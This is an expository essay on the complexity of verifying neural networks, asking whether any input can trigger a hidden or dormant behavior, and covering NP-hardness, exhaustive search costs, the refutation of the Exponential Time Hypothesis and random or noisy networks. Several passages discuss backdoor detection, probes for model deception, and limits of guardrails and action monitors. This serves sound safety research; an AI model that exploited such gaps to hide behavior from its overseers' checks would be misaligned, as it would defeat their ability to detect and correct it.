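Computers round numbers, so a guarantee that assumes exact arithmetic can fail on a real machine. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that the problem is still NP-complete for ReLU networks with rounded weights and calculations. The satisfiability proof needs only simple weights such as 0, 1/2 and 1, and sums no larger than the number of clauses. A thousand clauses need ten bits for the integer part, which is too many for an 8-bit format, but a network can avoid the large sum by combining clause values in pairs. For a pair p and q, ReLU(p + q − 1) never exceeds 1 and is positive only if both p and q are positive.

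According to Alsmann and colleagues, many people mistakenly think that rounding makes verification harder than NP. This belief stems from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which proves PSPACE-hardness for conditions written in bit-vector logic, a language that can refer to the individual bits of a number. PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP and the whole polynomial hierarchy.

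Alsmann and colleagues find that if the network is already rounded, the problem stays NP-complete when bit-vector conditions are added. It becomes PSPACE-hard if the number of bits is also a separate part of the question. One can then write "use 1,000,000 bits per number" in a few characters, so a single input can be far longer than the question and no longer serves as a short witness. Inputs don't grow this way for a model that runs in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic.

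Language models also contain smooth functions, such as the exponentials in their attention layers. Over exact real numbers, these could make verification impossible. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) study networks with ReLU units and several smooth functions, including the sigmoid and tanh. They show that an algorithm for verifying such networks exists if and only if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the second algorithm exists, and the question was still open when they wrote. The difficulty comes from exact equality, because computing an expression to a billion decimal places may not settle whether it is exactly zero.

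A small tolerance removes this obstacle. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification with an error tolerance is NP-complete. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that this holds even for networks only six units wide with any common smooth activation function. In that paper's version of the problem, an algorithm must distinguish networks where some input brings the output within δ of a target region from networks where no input brings it within 2δ, and it may give either answer for networks in between. The result does not cover attention layers. Finite precision also removes the obstacle in a deployed model, because there are only finitely many numbers to compare.

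### Unlimited length and unlimited time

The problem becomes much harder when the prompt or the running time has no limit. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study transformers that read a string and accept or reject it. They prove that if strings can have any length and the arithmetic is exact, no algorithm can decide whether a given transformer accepts at least one string.

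The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The task is to decide whether square tiles of several given kinds can fill a triangle of some size, with a given first tile, a given last tile, and rules about which kinds may be neighbors. No algorithm can decide this for every such puzzle. A string can list the tiles of a triangle row by row. For each tile, one part of the attention layer looks up the next tile in the row, another looks up the tile in the same column of the next row, and small ReLU networks check the rules. The transformer accepts exactly the strings that list a solution to the puzzle.

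If the question includes a maximum input length n, the problem is decidable, because an algorithm can try every string up to that length. Its complexity class depends on how n counts toward the size of the question. The problem is NP-complete if a limit of a million tokens counts as a million units, and NEXPTIME-complete if it counts as the seven digits of 1,000,000. In the second case, an input that triggers the behavior can be exponentially longer than the question. The first convention suits language models better, because the context window is small compared with the model. Sälzer and colleagues prove hardness for attention that considers only the highest-scoring positions, and leave open whether the result holds for the softmax attention that most models use.

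The trigger question can still be very hard when precision is limited but input length is not. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers whose attention picks a single position at each step. Such a transformer can accept only strings whose parts are numbered, from 0000 to 1111 for four-bit numbers. With N-bit numbers, the string can represent a memory of 2^N cells, and a computer with that much memory can run for about 2^(2^N) steps before it accepts. The length of the shortest accepted string may therefore be doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Both the trigger question and equivalence are EXPSPACE-complete for these transformers, so they require exponential memory in the worst case. Complexity theorists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete and NEXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms, whether or not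 P equals NP. But a string longer than a deployed model's context window cannot trigger any behavior in that model.

State space models, which read text one token at a time while updating a fixed-size memory, follow a similar pattern. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the problem is undecidable for them in general and identifies two practical restrictions that make it decidable.

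The question can be undecidable even for a small network if there is no limit on how long the network runs. Bournez and colleagues take a ReLU network four units wide and repeatedly feed its output back in as its input. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, they construct such a network that carries out the machine's steps. Two of the network's four numbers store the contents of the machine's tape in the base-4 code from the previous section. Most inputs don't encode a valid tape, and one of these could reach the forbidden region without corresponding to any real computation. The fourth number prevents this by recording the largest error so far in the digits that the machine reads. The forbidden region includes only states where this number is zero, so an input can't reach it after producing an error.

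| System | Limit | Does any input trigger the behavior? |
|---|---|---|
| Text-generating transformer (Yu and colleagues) | length of prompt and answer | NP-complete |
| Transformer encoder (Sälzer and colleagues) | length, counted in full | NP-complete |
| The same | length, written in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same, with exact arithmetic | none | undecidable |
| Single-position attention (Bergsträßer and colleagues) | precision only | EXPSPACE-complete |
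| Repeated ReLU network (Bournez and colleagues) | steps, counted in full | NP-complete |
| The same | steps, written in digits | NEXPTIME-complete |
| The same | none | undecidable |

Premise 2 of the skeptical argument is therefore reasonably accurate for a chatbot that gives one answer of limited length. It may understate the difficulty for an agent that runs indefinitely and keeps notes in external files, which can serve as an unlimited tape. A step limit brings the question back into NP if it is low enough that someone could run the agent to the end. A limit of 10^18 steps is too high, because nobody could run the agent long enough to check even one candidate trigger.

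### When the behavior has no quick test

The NP results also assume that the test for the behavior runs quickly. Checking a proposed trigger means running the network on it and then running the test, so the trigger is of little use as evidence if nobody can tell whether the behavior occurred.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect filter for forbidden outputs exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. A program can enforce a rule about form, such as a ban on certain phrases, by searching the text in a single pass. But a rule about truth can be impossible to enforce, since no algorithm can tell all the true statements of arithmetic from the false ones.

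Rules about what a program does when someone runs it can be impossible to enforce too. Adding a harmful command to the end of any harmless program creates a new program that does harm exactly when the original finishes. A perfect test for harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If the rule covers only harm within the first million steps, the test can run the program for that many steps. Limiting the length of outputs also makes the problem decidable, because a finite list of the forbidden outputs exists, but Amer and colleagues show that no general method produces a correct test from the length limit. They also cite a result by Ball and colleagues that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where an exact one does.

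A test may also contain its own quantifiers. If the bad behavior is writing code with a security hole, and the code always finishes quickly, the witness can include both the prompt and an attack that exploits the hole, so the question stays in NP. But if the bad behavior is writing an alarm program that never goes off, the question becomes "is there a prompt such that, for every input to the alarm program, the alarm stays silent?" This has the same ∃∀ pattern as the patch problem, so a prompt is no longer enough for a quick check.

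"The model is deceiving us" has to be made precise before it can serve as a behavior test. Amer and colleagues point out that the word "deception" alone cannot establish undecidability, because one must first specify the property and the computations it applies to. For the same reason, the word alone cannot establish that a test for deception would be fast. Deception seems to depend on what the model represents internally as well as on what it outputs. A test can use both, since running a network computes the values of all its hidden units. For example, a test might return 1 if the model's output contradicts a fact while a probe (a simple classifier applied to the hidden units) indicates that the model represents the fact as true. Such a test is fast and keeps the trigger question in NP.

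But the answer would be about the probe. Even if no input triggers the probe, the model may still deceive in ways the probe misses, and an input that does trigger it may be a false positive. The same problem arises when a second language model judges the answers, because the search then covers the mistakes of both models. Amer and colleagues similarly argue that a lie detector's success on known cases does not show that it would catch unfamiliar forms of deception.

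Tests for specific actions are more dependable. Amer and colleagues show that if the forbidden behavior is a particular command, such as deleting a database, a monitor that sees every command before it runs can block exactly the forbidden ones. Checking for the command is also a fast behavior test, because it only requires searching the record of the agent's actions. This test misses harm done through ordinary commands, such as writing a file with dangerous contents.

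## What NP-completeness implies about running time

NP-completeness alone implies that, if P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm answers the trigger question correctly for every network. This is weaker than the third premise of the skeptical argument, that no algorithm can solve NP-complete problems at the scale of real models.

Whether P and NP differ was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Fortnow believes that they differ but expects no proof soon. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. That result covers only computations that use additions and multiplications, so it does not rule out a fast algorithm for the trigger question.

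The bound in that proof also illustrates how little a proof of P ≠ NP might imply about actual running times. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), computing the permanent, a certain polynomial in the entries of an n-by-n table, takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) operations. This is n^((log n)^(1/3)), which eventually outgrows every fixed power of n. But if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the bound is only about n^2.2 for n = 1,000 and n^2.7 for n = 1,000,000.

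Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* that NP-hardness gives no information about which superpolynomial running time a problem needs. Both 2^√n and 2^n grow faster than any polynomial, but for n = 1,000 the first is about 3 billion steps, which a laptop can handle, and the second is about 10^301.

A polynomial-time algorithm could also be too slow to use. If an algorithm takes a number of steps equal to the cube of the number of weights, it would need 10^33 steps on a model with 100 billion weights, or about 32 million years on a computer that performs 10^18 steps per second. Fortnow points out that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to run, and that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about if P ≠ NP.

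NP-completeness implies nothing about the running time needed for a single network. Once we fix the network, the allowed inputs and the behavior test, the trigger question has one answer. A program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives that answer immediately, though we may not know which program is right. Yao warns that checking a powerful AI could take longer than the age of the universe. This warning is about particular systems, so it needs evidence beyond coNP-completeness.

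### What exhaustive search costs

Exhaustive search can cover every input to a ReLU network by solving one linear program for each pattern of active and inactive units. A hundred units have 2^100 patterns, or about 10^30, but many of these may never occur. In the network from Bollig that outputs the larger of x1 and x2, the three hidden units switch on or off only at the lines x1 = x2 and x2 = 0. These lines divide the plane into four regions, and the network is linear on each, so the search needs only four linear programs rather than one for each of the eight possible patterns.

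*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that lists these regions for any ReLU network. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches along a flat boundary, and the algorithm first lists the regions between these boundaries. The first layer is linear within each region, so the units of the second layer also have flat boundaries there, which divide the region further. The algorithm repeats this for each later hidden layer, then uses linear programming to check each final region for triggers.

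Suppose the network has d inputs and ℓ layers, including the output layer, and each of its ℓ − 1 hidden layers has at most n units. The algorithm then takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a polynomial in the length N of the question. For one hidden layer of 100 units and ten inputs, n^((ℓ−1)d) is 100^10, or 10^20. The exact maximum number of regions is lower. A hundred boundaries in ten dimensions create at most C(100,0) + C(100,1) + … + C(100,10) regions, or about 1.9 × 10^13, where C(100,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the boundaries. A second hidden layer of 100 units can cut each region into up to that many pieces, which raises the limit to about 4 × 10^26.

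For a language model, exhaustive search means running the model on every possible prompt. The table assumes a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a computer that tries a billion prompts per second, far faster than anyone can run a large model.

| What the search tries | Number of cases | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Regions, 100 units in one hidden layer, 2 inputs | 5,051 | 5 microseconds |
| Regions, the same layer, 10 inputs | 1.9 × 10^13 | 5 hours |
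| All on-off patterns of 100 units | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |
| Prompts of 3 tokens | 10^15 | 12 days |
| Prompts of 4 tokens | 10^20 | 3,200 years |
| Prompts of 20 tokens | 10^100 | 3 × 10^83 years |

These running times are for one method, and another method may be faster. A thousand numbers have about 10^2567 possible orderings, but a computer sorts them almost instantly without trying the orderings one by one.

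Exhaustive search can be much quicker when a trigger exists, because it may find one in the first region it tries. If there is no trigger, the search has to cover every region. Each region then has a short proof that it contains no trigger. For one region in Bollig's example, adding the constraints x1 ≥ 4 and −x1 ≥ −3 gives the contradiction 0 ≥ 1. With ten inputs, such a contradiction never needs more than eleven of the constraints, so recording it might take about 100 bytes. The records for 1.9 × 10^13 regions would fill about two petabytes, whereas a trigger for the same network is ten numbers.

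A cleverer proof can rule out many regions at once, and practical verifiers save most of their time this way. But if NP and coNP differ, some trigger-free networks have no short proof that no trigger exists. When a sound and complete verifier finishes running on a trigger-free network, its log is a proof that no trigger exists, because anyone can check it by repeating the steps. So no such verifier can be quick on all trigger-free networks, however well it chooses what to try next. If NP and coNP are equal but P and NP differ, every trigger-free network has a short proof, but no algorithm can find all of those proofs quickly.

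### Networks with few inputs

Networks with few inputs might be easy, because for a fixed number of inputs d and layers ℓ, the region count n^((ℓ−1)d) is a polynomial in n. But the exponent grows with d. An algorithm that takes f(d) · N^c steps, where c is a constant and f can be any function of d, would be much better. Problems with such an algorithm are called *fixed-parameter tractable* and form the class FPT. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, an algorithm that takes 2^d · N steps needs about a million, while one that takes N^d steps needs 10^30.

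The usual evidence that a problem is not in FPT comes from the *W-hierarchy*, a series of classes W[1], W[2] and so on, each of which contains the one before. The classes are defined using the question of whether a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" gates, can be made to output "true" by setting exactly k of its inputs to "true". A gate is called large if it has more than two inputs. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this question for circuits of some fixed depth in which no path from an input to the output passes through more than t large gates. The reduction must keep k below some function of the original parameter.

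The standard hard problem for W[1] is Clique, which asks whether a graph has k vertices that are all connected to one another. Trying every group of k vertices takes about n^k steps. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that no algorithm solves Clique in f(k) · n^c steps. Hardness results here rely on it in the same way that results about ordinary running times rely on P ≠ NP.

Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether the output of an ℓ-layer ReLU network can be positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard when d is the parameter. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm runs in f(d) · N^c time, even for one hidden layer. Wurm's proof could not establish this because it uses one input for each variable of the formula, so d grows with the formula. The new proof uses a network whose number of inputs depends only on the size of the clique.

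The reduction starts from a version of Clique in which every vertex has one of k colors and the clique must contain one vertex of each color. The network has one input per color. Each vertex is assigned a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum. The output rises by 1 for each input that equals the number of a vertex of its color, and by 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum equals the sum of the numbers of two vertices joined by an edge. Each of these increases is a narrow spike, which three ReLU units are enough to create.

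Suppose that two red vertices have the numbers 1 and 2, a green vertex has 4, and a blue vertex has 8. Edges join 1 to 4, 4 to 8, and 2 to 8. The input (1, 4, 8) scores 5, with 3 for its vertices and only 2 for its edges, because no edge has the sum 1 + 8 = 9. The input (2, 4, 8) also scores 5. If we add an edge between 1 and 8, then (1, 4, 8) scores 6, which is the maximum for three colors. Inputs that are only near these numbers are subject to the same limit, because a score above 5 is possible only if all six spikes are above zero, which picks out one vertex of each color and an edge between every two of them.

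With more hidden layers, the inputs can encode which variables are true in a longer formula, and the later layers can compute its alternating "and" and "or" operations. Each extra layer allows one more alternation and so adds a level of the W-hierarchy. Keeping the number of inputs small does not help if the network can be deep. Froese and colleagues show that even with a single input, the problem is hard for every level of the W-hierarchy when the number of layers is the parameter.

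Part of the motivation for studying small d is the common assumption that real data lie near a low-dimensional surface inside the input space. This gives little reason for optimism about finding triggers, because a dormant behavior may depend on an input unlike any ordinary data, and a search confined to that surface would miss it.

W[1]-hardness does not rule out large improvements on exhaustive search, such as an algorithm that takes N^√d steps. For N = 1,000 and d = 100, that is 10^30 steps instead of 10^300. Froese and colleagues ruled out such algorithms under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They proved that if the hypothesis is true, no algorithm takes f(d) · N^o(d) steps, where o(d) means an exponent that grows more slowly than d, so listing the regions is essentially optimal. Their paper is dated September 3, 2026, and the hypothesis turned out to be false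 less than eight weeks later.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis and its refutation

Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH) in 1999. It states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas with n variables. Researchers have used ETH to derive specific lower bounds on running time for hundreds of problems, which they could not derive from P ≠ NP alone. A stronger version, SETH, states that the best possible running time for SAT gets arbitrarily close to 2^n as the allowed clause length grows.

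On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its AI that ETH is false, and SETH falls with it. For formulas with n variables, m clauses and any fixed clause length, the new algorithm decides satisfiability in

> (n + m)^O(1) · 2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

steps, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The O stands for constants that do not depend on n. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks toward zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every c > 0. OpenAI also released a machine-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH.

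Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found another such algorithm on October 16 with no human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. Simpler proofs followed within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes one of them, an 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November.

The fraction shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1.05 for a thousand variables, 0.97 for a million and 0.66 for 2^100 variables. If the hidden constant were 1, the new bound for a million variables would be about 2^(970,000), compared with 2^(1,000,000) for trying every assignment.

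The actual algorithm does not save even this much on any formula that a computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that the version that attains the bound above searches exhaustively on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and that the version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so on every formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. Even the smaller threshold has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Later algorithms may have lower thresholds, but for now the refutation has no effect on how long a verifier takes.

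### Why translating a network into 3-SAT does not help

Even a version of the new algorithm with a small threshold would help little with the trigger question. Fortnow points out that the algorithm works for satisfiability with clauses of fixed length, not for NP problems in general. It doesn't improve on the best algorithms for the traveling salesman problem, which take about 2^n steps for n cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

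Even a small increase in the number of variables can cancel the saving from the new bound. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses problems that ask for a connected set of vertices in a graph. It considers an encoding in which each vertex records the name of a neighbor in a tree. Each name takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. The new bound then gives an exponent of about n · √log n · log log n, which is larger than n, so the translation more than offsets the saving.

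Translating a network adds far more variables than that. The standard method, the *Tseitin encoding*, first writes the computation as a circuit and then adds a new variable for the output of every gate. For a gate that computes z = (x or y), Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, list the three clauses

> (not-x or z) and (not-y or z) and (x or y or not-z),

which force z to have the right value. One last clause requires the behavior test to return 1. The satisfying assignments then correspond exactly to the triggers.

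Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes many gates, but even if each weight needed only one, a language model with 100 billion weights would produce a formula with at least 100 billion variables. A prompt of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contains only about 332 bits, so trying every prompt takes about 2^332 runs. To compete, the new algorithm would have to shrink the exponent by a factor of about 300 million. For 100 billion variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.86.

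The same problem affects a more general consequence of the refutation. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the algorithm also speeds up the search for any witness that a machine can check in T steps. But the new exponent is slightly smaller than T, rather than slightly smaller than the length of the witness. Checking one prompt means running the model, which takes at least 100 billion steps in this example.

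Almost all of the new variables are redundant, since the 332 bits of the prompt determine the value of every gate in the circuit. A solver could guess those bits and calculate the rest, but the new bound counts every variable. The natural target for the translation is therefore Circuit-SAT, which asks whether any input makes a given circuit output "true". Paturi (2018), in *Genesis of ETH and SETH*, notes that every problem in NP reduces to Circuit-SAT without increasing its natural measure of size, which here would be the 332 bits.

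The refutation does not provide a faster algorithm for Circuit-SAT, measured by the number of inputs n. Such an algorithm would also work for formulas with clauses of any length, since these formulas are simple circuits. Brunner and colleagues note that it remains open whether any algorithm can solve even these formulas in about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c below 1, such as 0.99.

The networks in the hardness proofs do translate well. Reading the formula off the connections of Wurm's network adds no variables, so the new algorithm applies directly. The refutation therefore gives a better asymptotic bound for networks that nobody would train, but not for a large model with a short prompt.

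### Which lower bounds survive

The proofs of NP-hardness and W-hardness don't use ETH, so they still hold. The argument for specific running-time bounds did use it, so that argument fails. Fortnow stresses that the consequences of ETH are not necessarily false. Nobody has found an f(d) · N^o(d) algorithm for the trigger question, but the argument that none exists no longer holds.

| Claim about the hardest networks | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
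|---|---|---|
| The trigger question is NP-complete | none | proved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | assumption open |
| Some trigger-free networks have no short proof | NP ≠ coNP | assumption open |
| No f(d) · N^c algorithm for d inputs | FPT ≠ W[1] | assumption open |
| No f(d) · N^o(d) algorithm for d inputs | ETH | support lost |
| No 2^o(u) algorithm for u units | ETH | support lost |

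The refutation of ETH removed one argument for FPT ≠ W[1], because ETH implied it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, explains why FPT ≠ W[1] could still be true. A class called M[1] lies between FPT and W[1], and a version of ETH is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1]. The refutation therefore makes FPT and M[1] equal, but W[1] may be larger than both. Nobody knows how to use the new algorithm to solve Clique in f(k) · n^c steps.

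Szeider has proposed a replacement for ETH that would restore the bound for d inputs. It concerns the problem of finding a clique with one vertex from each row in a graph whose vertices form a k-by-k grid. There are k^k ways to choose the vertices, and the hypothesis is that no algorithm does much better than trying them all. Molter reports that this would again rule out f(k) · n^o(k) algorithms for Clique. The reduction by Froese and colleagues would then rule out f(d) · N^o(d) algorithms for the trigger question. The evidence for the hypothesis is mainly that the obvious ways of applying the new algorithm to the grid problem fail. For example, translating the problem into 3-SAT again creates too many variables.

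An older assumption gives almost as strong a bound in terms of units. In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Brunner and colleagues show is equivalent to saying that, for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithm does not contradict this, because log log n / √log n shrinks more slowly than any fixed negative power of n.

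Brunner and colleagues also show that the same kind of bound applies to any problem with a reduction that turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into a question of size proportional to n + m. Wurm's reduction meets this condition because its network has about 4n + 2m units. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm answers the trigger question for every network with u units in 2^(u^0.99) steps, even with an extra factor polynomial in the length of the question. Trying all patterns takes 2^u linear programs, so the hypothesis leaves little room for improvement in the worst case.

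A similar bound holds for the number of inputs. Wurm's construction works for clauses of any length, because it only adds up the literals in a clause and caps the sum at 1. It turns a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. An algorithm that answered the trigger question for d inputs in 2^(0.99d) steps, again up to a polynomial factor, would therefore solve satisfiability for clauses of any length in 2^(0.99n) steps, which nobody knows how to do. For networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1, trying every input takes 2^d runs, and no known algorithm guarantees a substantially smaller exponent for all such networks.

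## Whether random, perturbed or trained networks are easier

The fourth premise of the skeptical argument is that trained networks are not an easy special case. The hardness proofs cannot support this premise because they use specially designed networks. Complexity theorists have two standard ways to study instances that nobody designed to be hard.

*Average-case complexity* concerns whether some polynomial-time algorithm is right on all but a small fraction of instances, given a probability distribution over the instances of each size. An algorithm can sometimes meet this standard without examining its input. For example, in a random 3-SAT formula with n variables and 10n clauses, any given assignment satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8. The expected number of satisfying assignments is therefore 2^n · (7/8)^(10n), or about 0.53^n, which is about 10^−28 for 100 variables. A program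 that always prints "unsatisfiable" is almost never wrong on these formulas, but its output is no evidence that a particular formula is unsatisfiable.

The average-case problem in *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* excludes such programs. It takes a distribution over networks and conditions it on the network having a backdoor or on its having none, so a detector that always gives the same answer is no better than a coin toss. The essay does not settle which distribution to start from, beyond suggesting the models that come out of a training run on specific data. (The planted cryptographic backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are a separate average-case result, about networks that an attacker has altered.)

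"The distribution of trained networks" has no agreed mathematical definition. A developer could fix the architecture, data, optimizer and number of steps, and vary only the random starting weights. This defines a distribution that anyone with enough computing power could sample from by retraining, but it covers only one training recipe, and nobody has a formula for its probabilities. A complexity theorem also requires a distribution for every size of network, which means deciding how the data and the task grow with the network. The allowed inputs and the behavior test would need a distribution too. Theorists have mostly studied random weights instead, which describe a network before training.

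*Smoothed complexity* lies between worst-case and average-case complexity. An adversary chooses the instance, random noise slightly changes its numbers, and the running time is averaged over the noise alone. An algorithm is fast in this sense only if this average is polynomial for every instance the adversary could choose. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this idea to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though it is very slow on some specially built problems.

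### Random networks

An *adversarial example* is an input altered slightly so that the network's output changes a lot. Several theorems show that networks with random weights almost always have adversarial examples and that a simple search finds them.

The reason is easiest to see for a linear function f(x) = w · x, where w is a random vector of length 1 and x has d coordinates and length √d. The output is typically around 1 or −1, so moving x a distance of about 1 along w, in the right direction, flips the output's sign. If d is 10,000, x has length 100, so this is a change of about 1%. A step in a random direction changes the output by about 0.01 per unit of length, so it would have to be about as long as x itself to flip the sign.

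*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that random networks with one hidden layer behave in much the same way. The *gradient* points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. In these networks, the gradient has length around 1 and hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d, so the network is nearly linear there. A single step along the gradient then flips the sign of the output with high probability. For ReLU networks, the same direction works for most inputs. This resembles the universal patch discussed earlier, though a patch has to work on all inputs.

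Other theorems cover more kinds of random network. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) had already proved a version for ReLU networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before, using many small gradient steps. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to any fixed number of layers. It also shows that some very deep random networks compute almost constant functions, so they have no adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removes the upper limit on the width of the layers. The most recent result, in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks with smooth activation functions,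 where one step succeeds with probability at least 95%.

All of these theorems are about common behaviors. A random network's output is positive on about half of all inputs on average, so one can find out whether any input gives a positive output by trying a few at random. The theorems also show that an input with a positive output lies close to almost any starting point.

A gradient may not help find a rare trigger. In Wurm's network for the seven-clause formula, the final output and its gradient are both zero outside a small pyramid in one corner of the cube, so a gradient search that starts outside it has no direction to follow. With 100 variables and one satisfying assignment, almost every starting point has this problem.

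Proving absence can be difficult even for a random network. Suppose a network has 10,000 inputs and a hidden layer of a million ReLU units, scaled as in the theorem by Bubeck and colleagues, and that all input vectors of length 100 are allowed. Going as far as possible in the shared direction gives an output of about 50, so a behavior defined as "output above 40" has a trigger. The first layer makes a vector at most about 11 times as long, and the output never exceeds the length of the vector of hidden values, so no allowed input gives an output above about 1,100. These calculations don't settle whether any allowed input gives an output above 200. The network's near-linearity doesn't either, because it holds only close to a given input. Bubeck and colleagues write that over larger distances the function "might be very complicated".

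It is also unclear how far these results carry over to trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether networks stay nearly linear after training. Montanari and Wu cite a theorem that ReLU networks with one hidden layer also have adversarial examples after training, if they classify the training data perfectly and were trained on at most about √d examples, where d is the number of inputs to the network. For a network with 10,000 inputs, that is about 100 examples, far fewer than developers use in practice.

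Training can also make a simple search fail without removing the inputs it is meant to find. Bubeck and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers trained networks on adversarial examples found in one gradient step. The networks became somewhat robust to one-step attacks, but multi-step attacks still succeeded.

### Noise on every weight

The networks in the hardness proofs might be hard to check only because their weights are precisely chosen, in which case a little noise would make them easy to check. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives an example of a ReLU network that noise does simplify. The network uses 3n + 4 units to compute a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, but adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases removes most of the linear pieces.

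*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that noise doesn't remove the hardness in general. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a ReLU network, and then every weight and constant q becomes q + σZ, where σ is the noise level and Z is an independent draw from the standard normal distribution. The result is rounded to a fixed number of bits and limited to the range from −2 to 2. The allowed inputs and the output threshold stay the same.

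The adversary's network encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses and has one hidden layer. Each input x lies between 0 and 1, and a literal has the simple value x or 1 − x. For each clause there are four ReLU units, one for each of its literals and one for the clause as a whole. The output is

> g(x) = (2/3) · (sum over all literals of ReLU(ℓ − 1/2)) − (sum over all clauses of ReLU(L − 1/3)),

where ℓ is the value of a literal, which counts again each time it occurs, and L is the average of the three literal values in a clause. When all inputs are 0 or 1, every satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 to the output, no matter how many of its literals are true:

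| True literals in the clause | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the three literal units | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Subtracted by the clause unit | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Total | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Inputs between 0 and 1 never do better than the assignment they round to. To see why, let D be the average distance of a clause's three inputs from their rounded values. Some algebra shows that the clause adds min(L, 1/3) − D to the output. This is never more than 1/3. If the clause fails at the rounded assignment, each of its literals has a value equal to the distance of its input from 0 or 1, so L = D and the clause adds nothing or less. The largest possible output is therefore

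> (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied. For the eight-clause formula, unsat is 1 and the maximum is 7/3. If we replace (a or b or c) with a second copy of one of the other clauses, the assignment 000 satisfies all eight and the maximum rises to 8/3.

A difference of 1/3 is enough for an ordinary hardness proof, but noise would outweigh it in a large network. The network has up to 14m + 4 weights and constants, and the combined effect of changing all of them can grow in proportion to m. Soltanalian therefore uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The largest output is m/3 for a formula of the first kind and at most 3m/10 for one of the second kind. If the threshold is 19m/60,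 halfway between them, the largest output is at least m/60 away from it in both cases, a margin that also grows in proportion to m.

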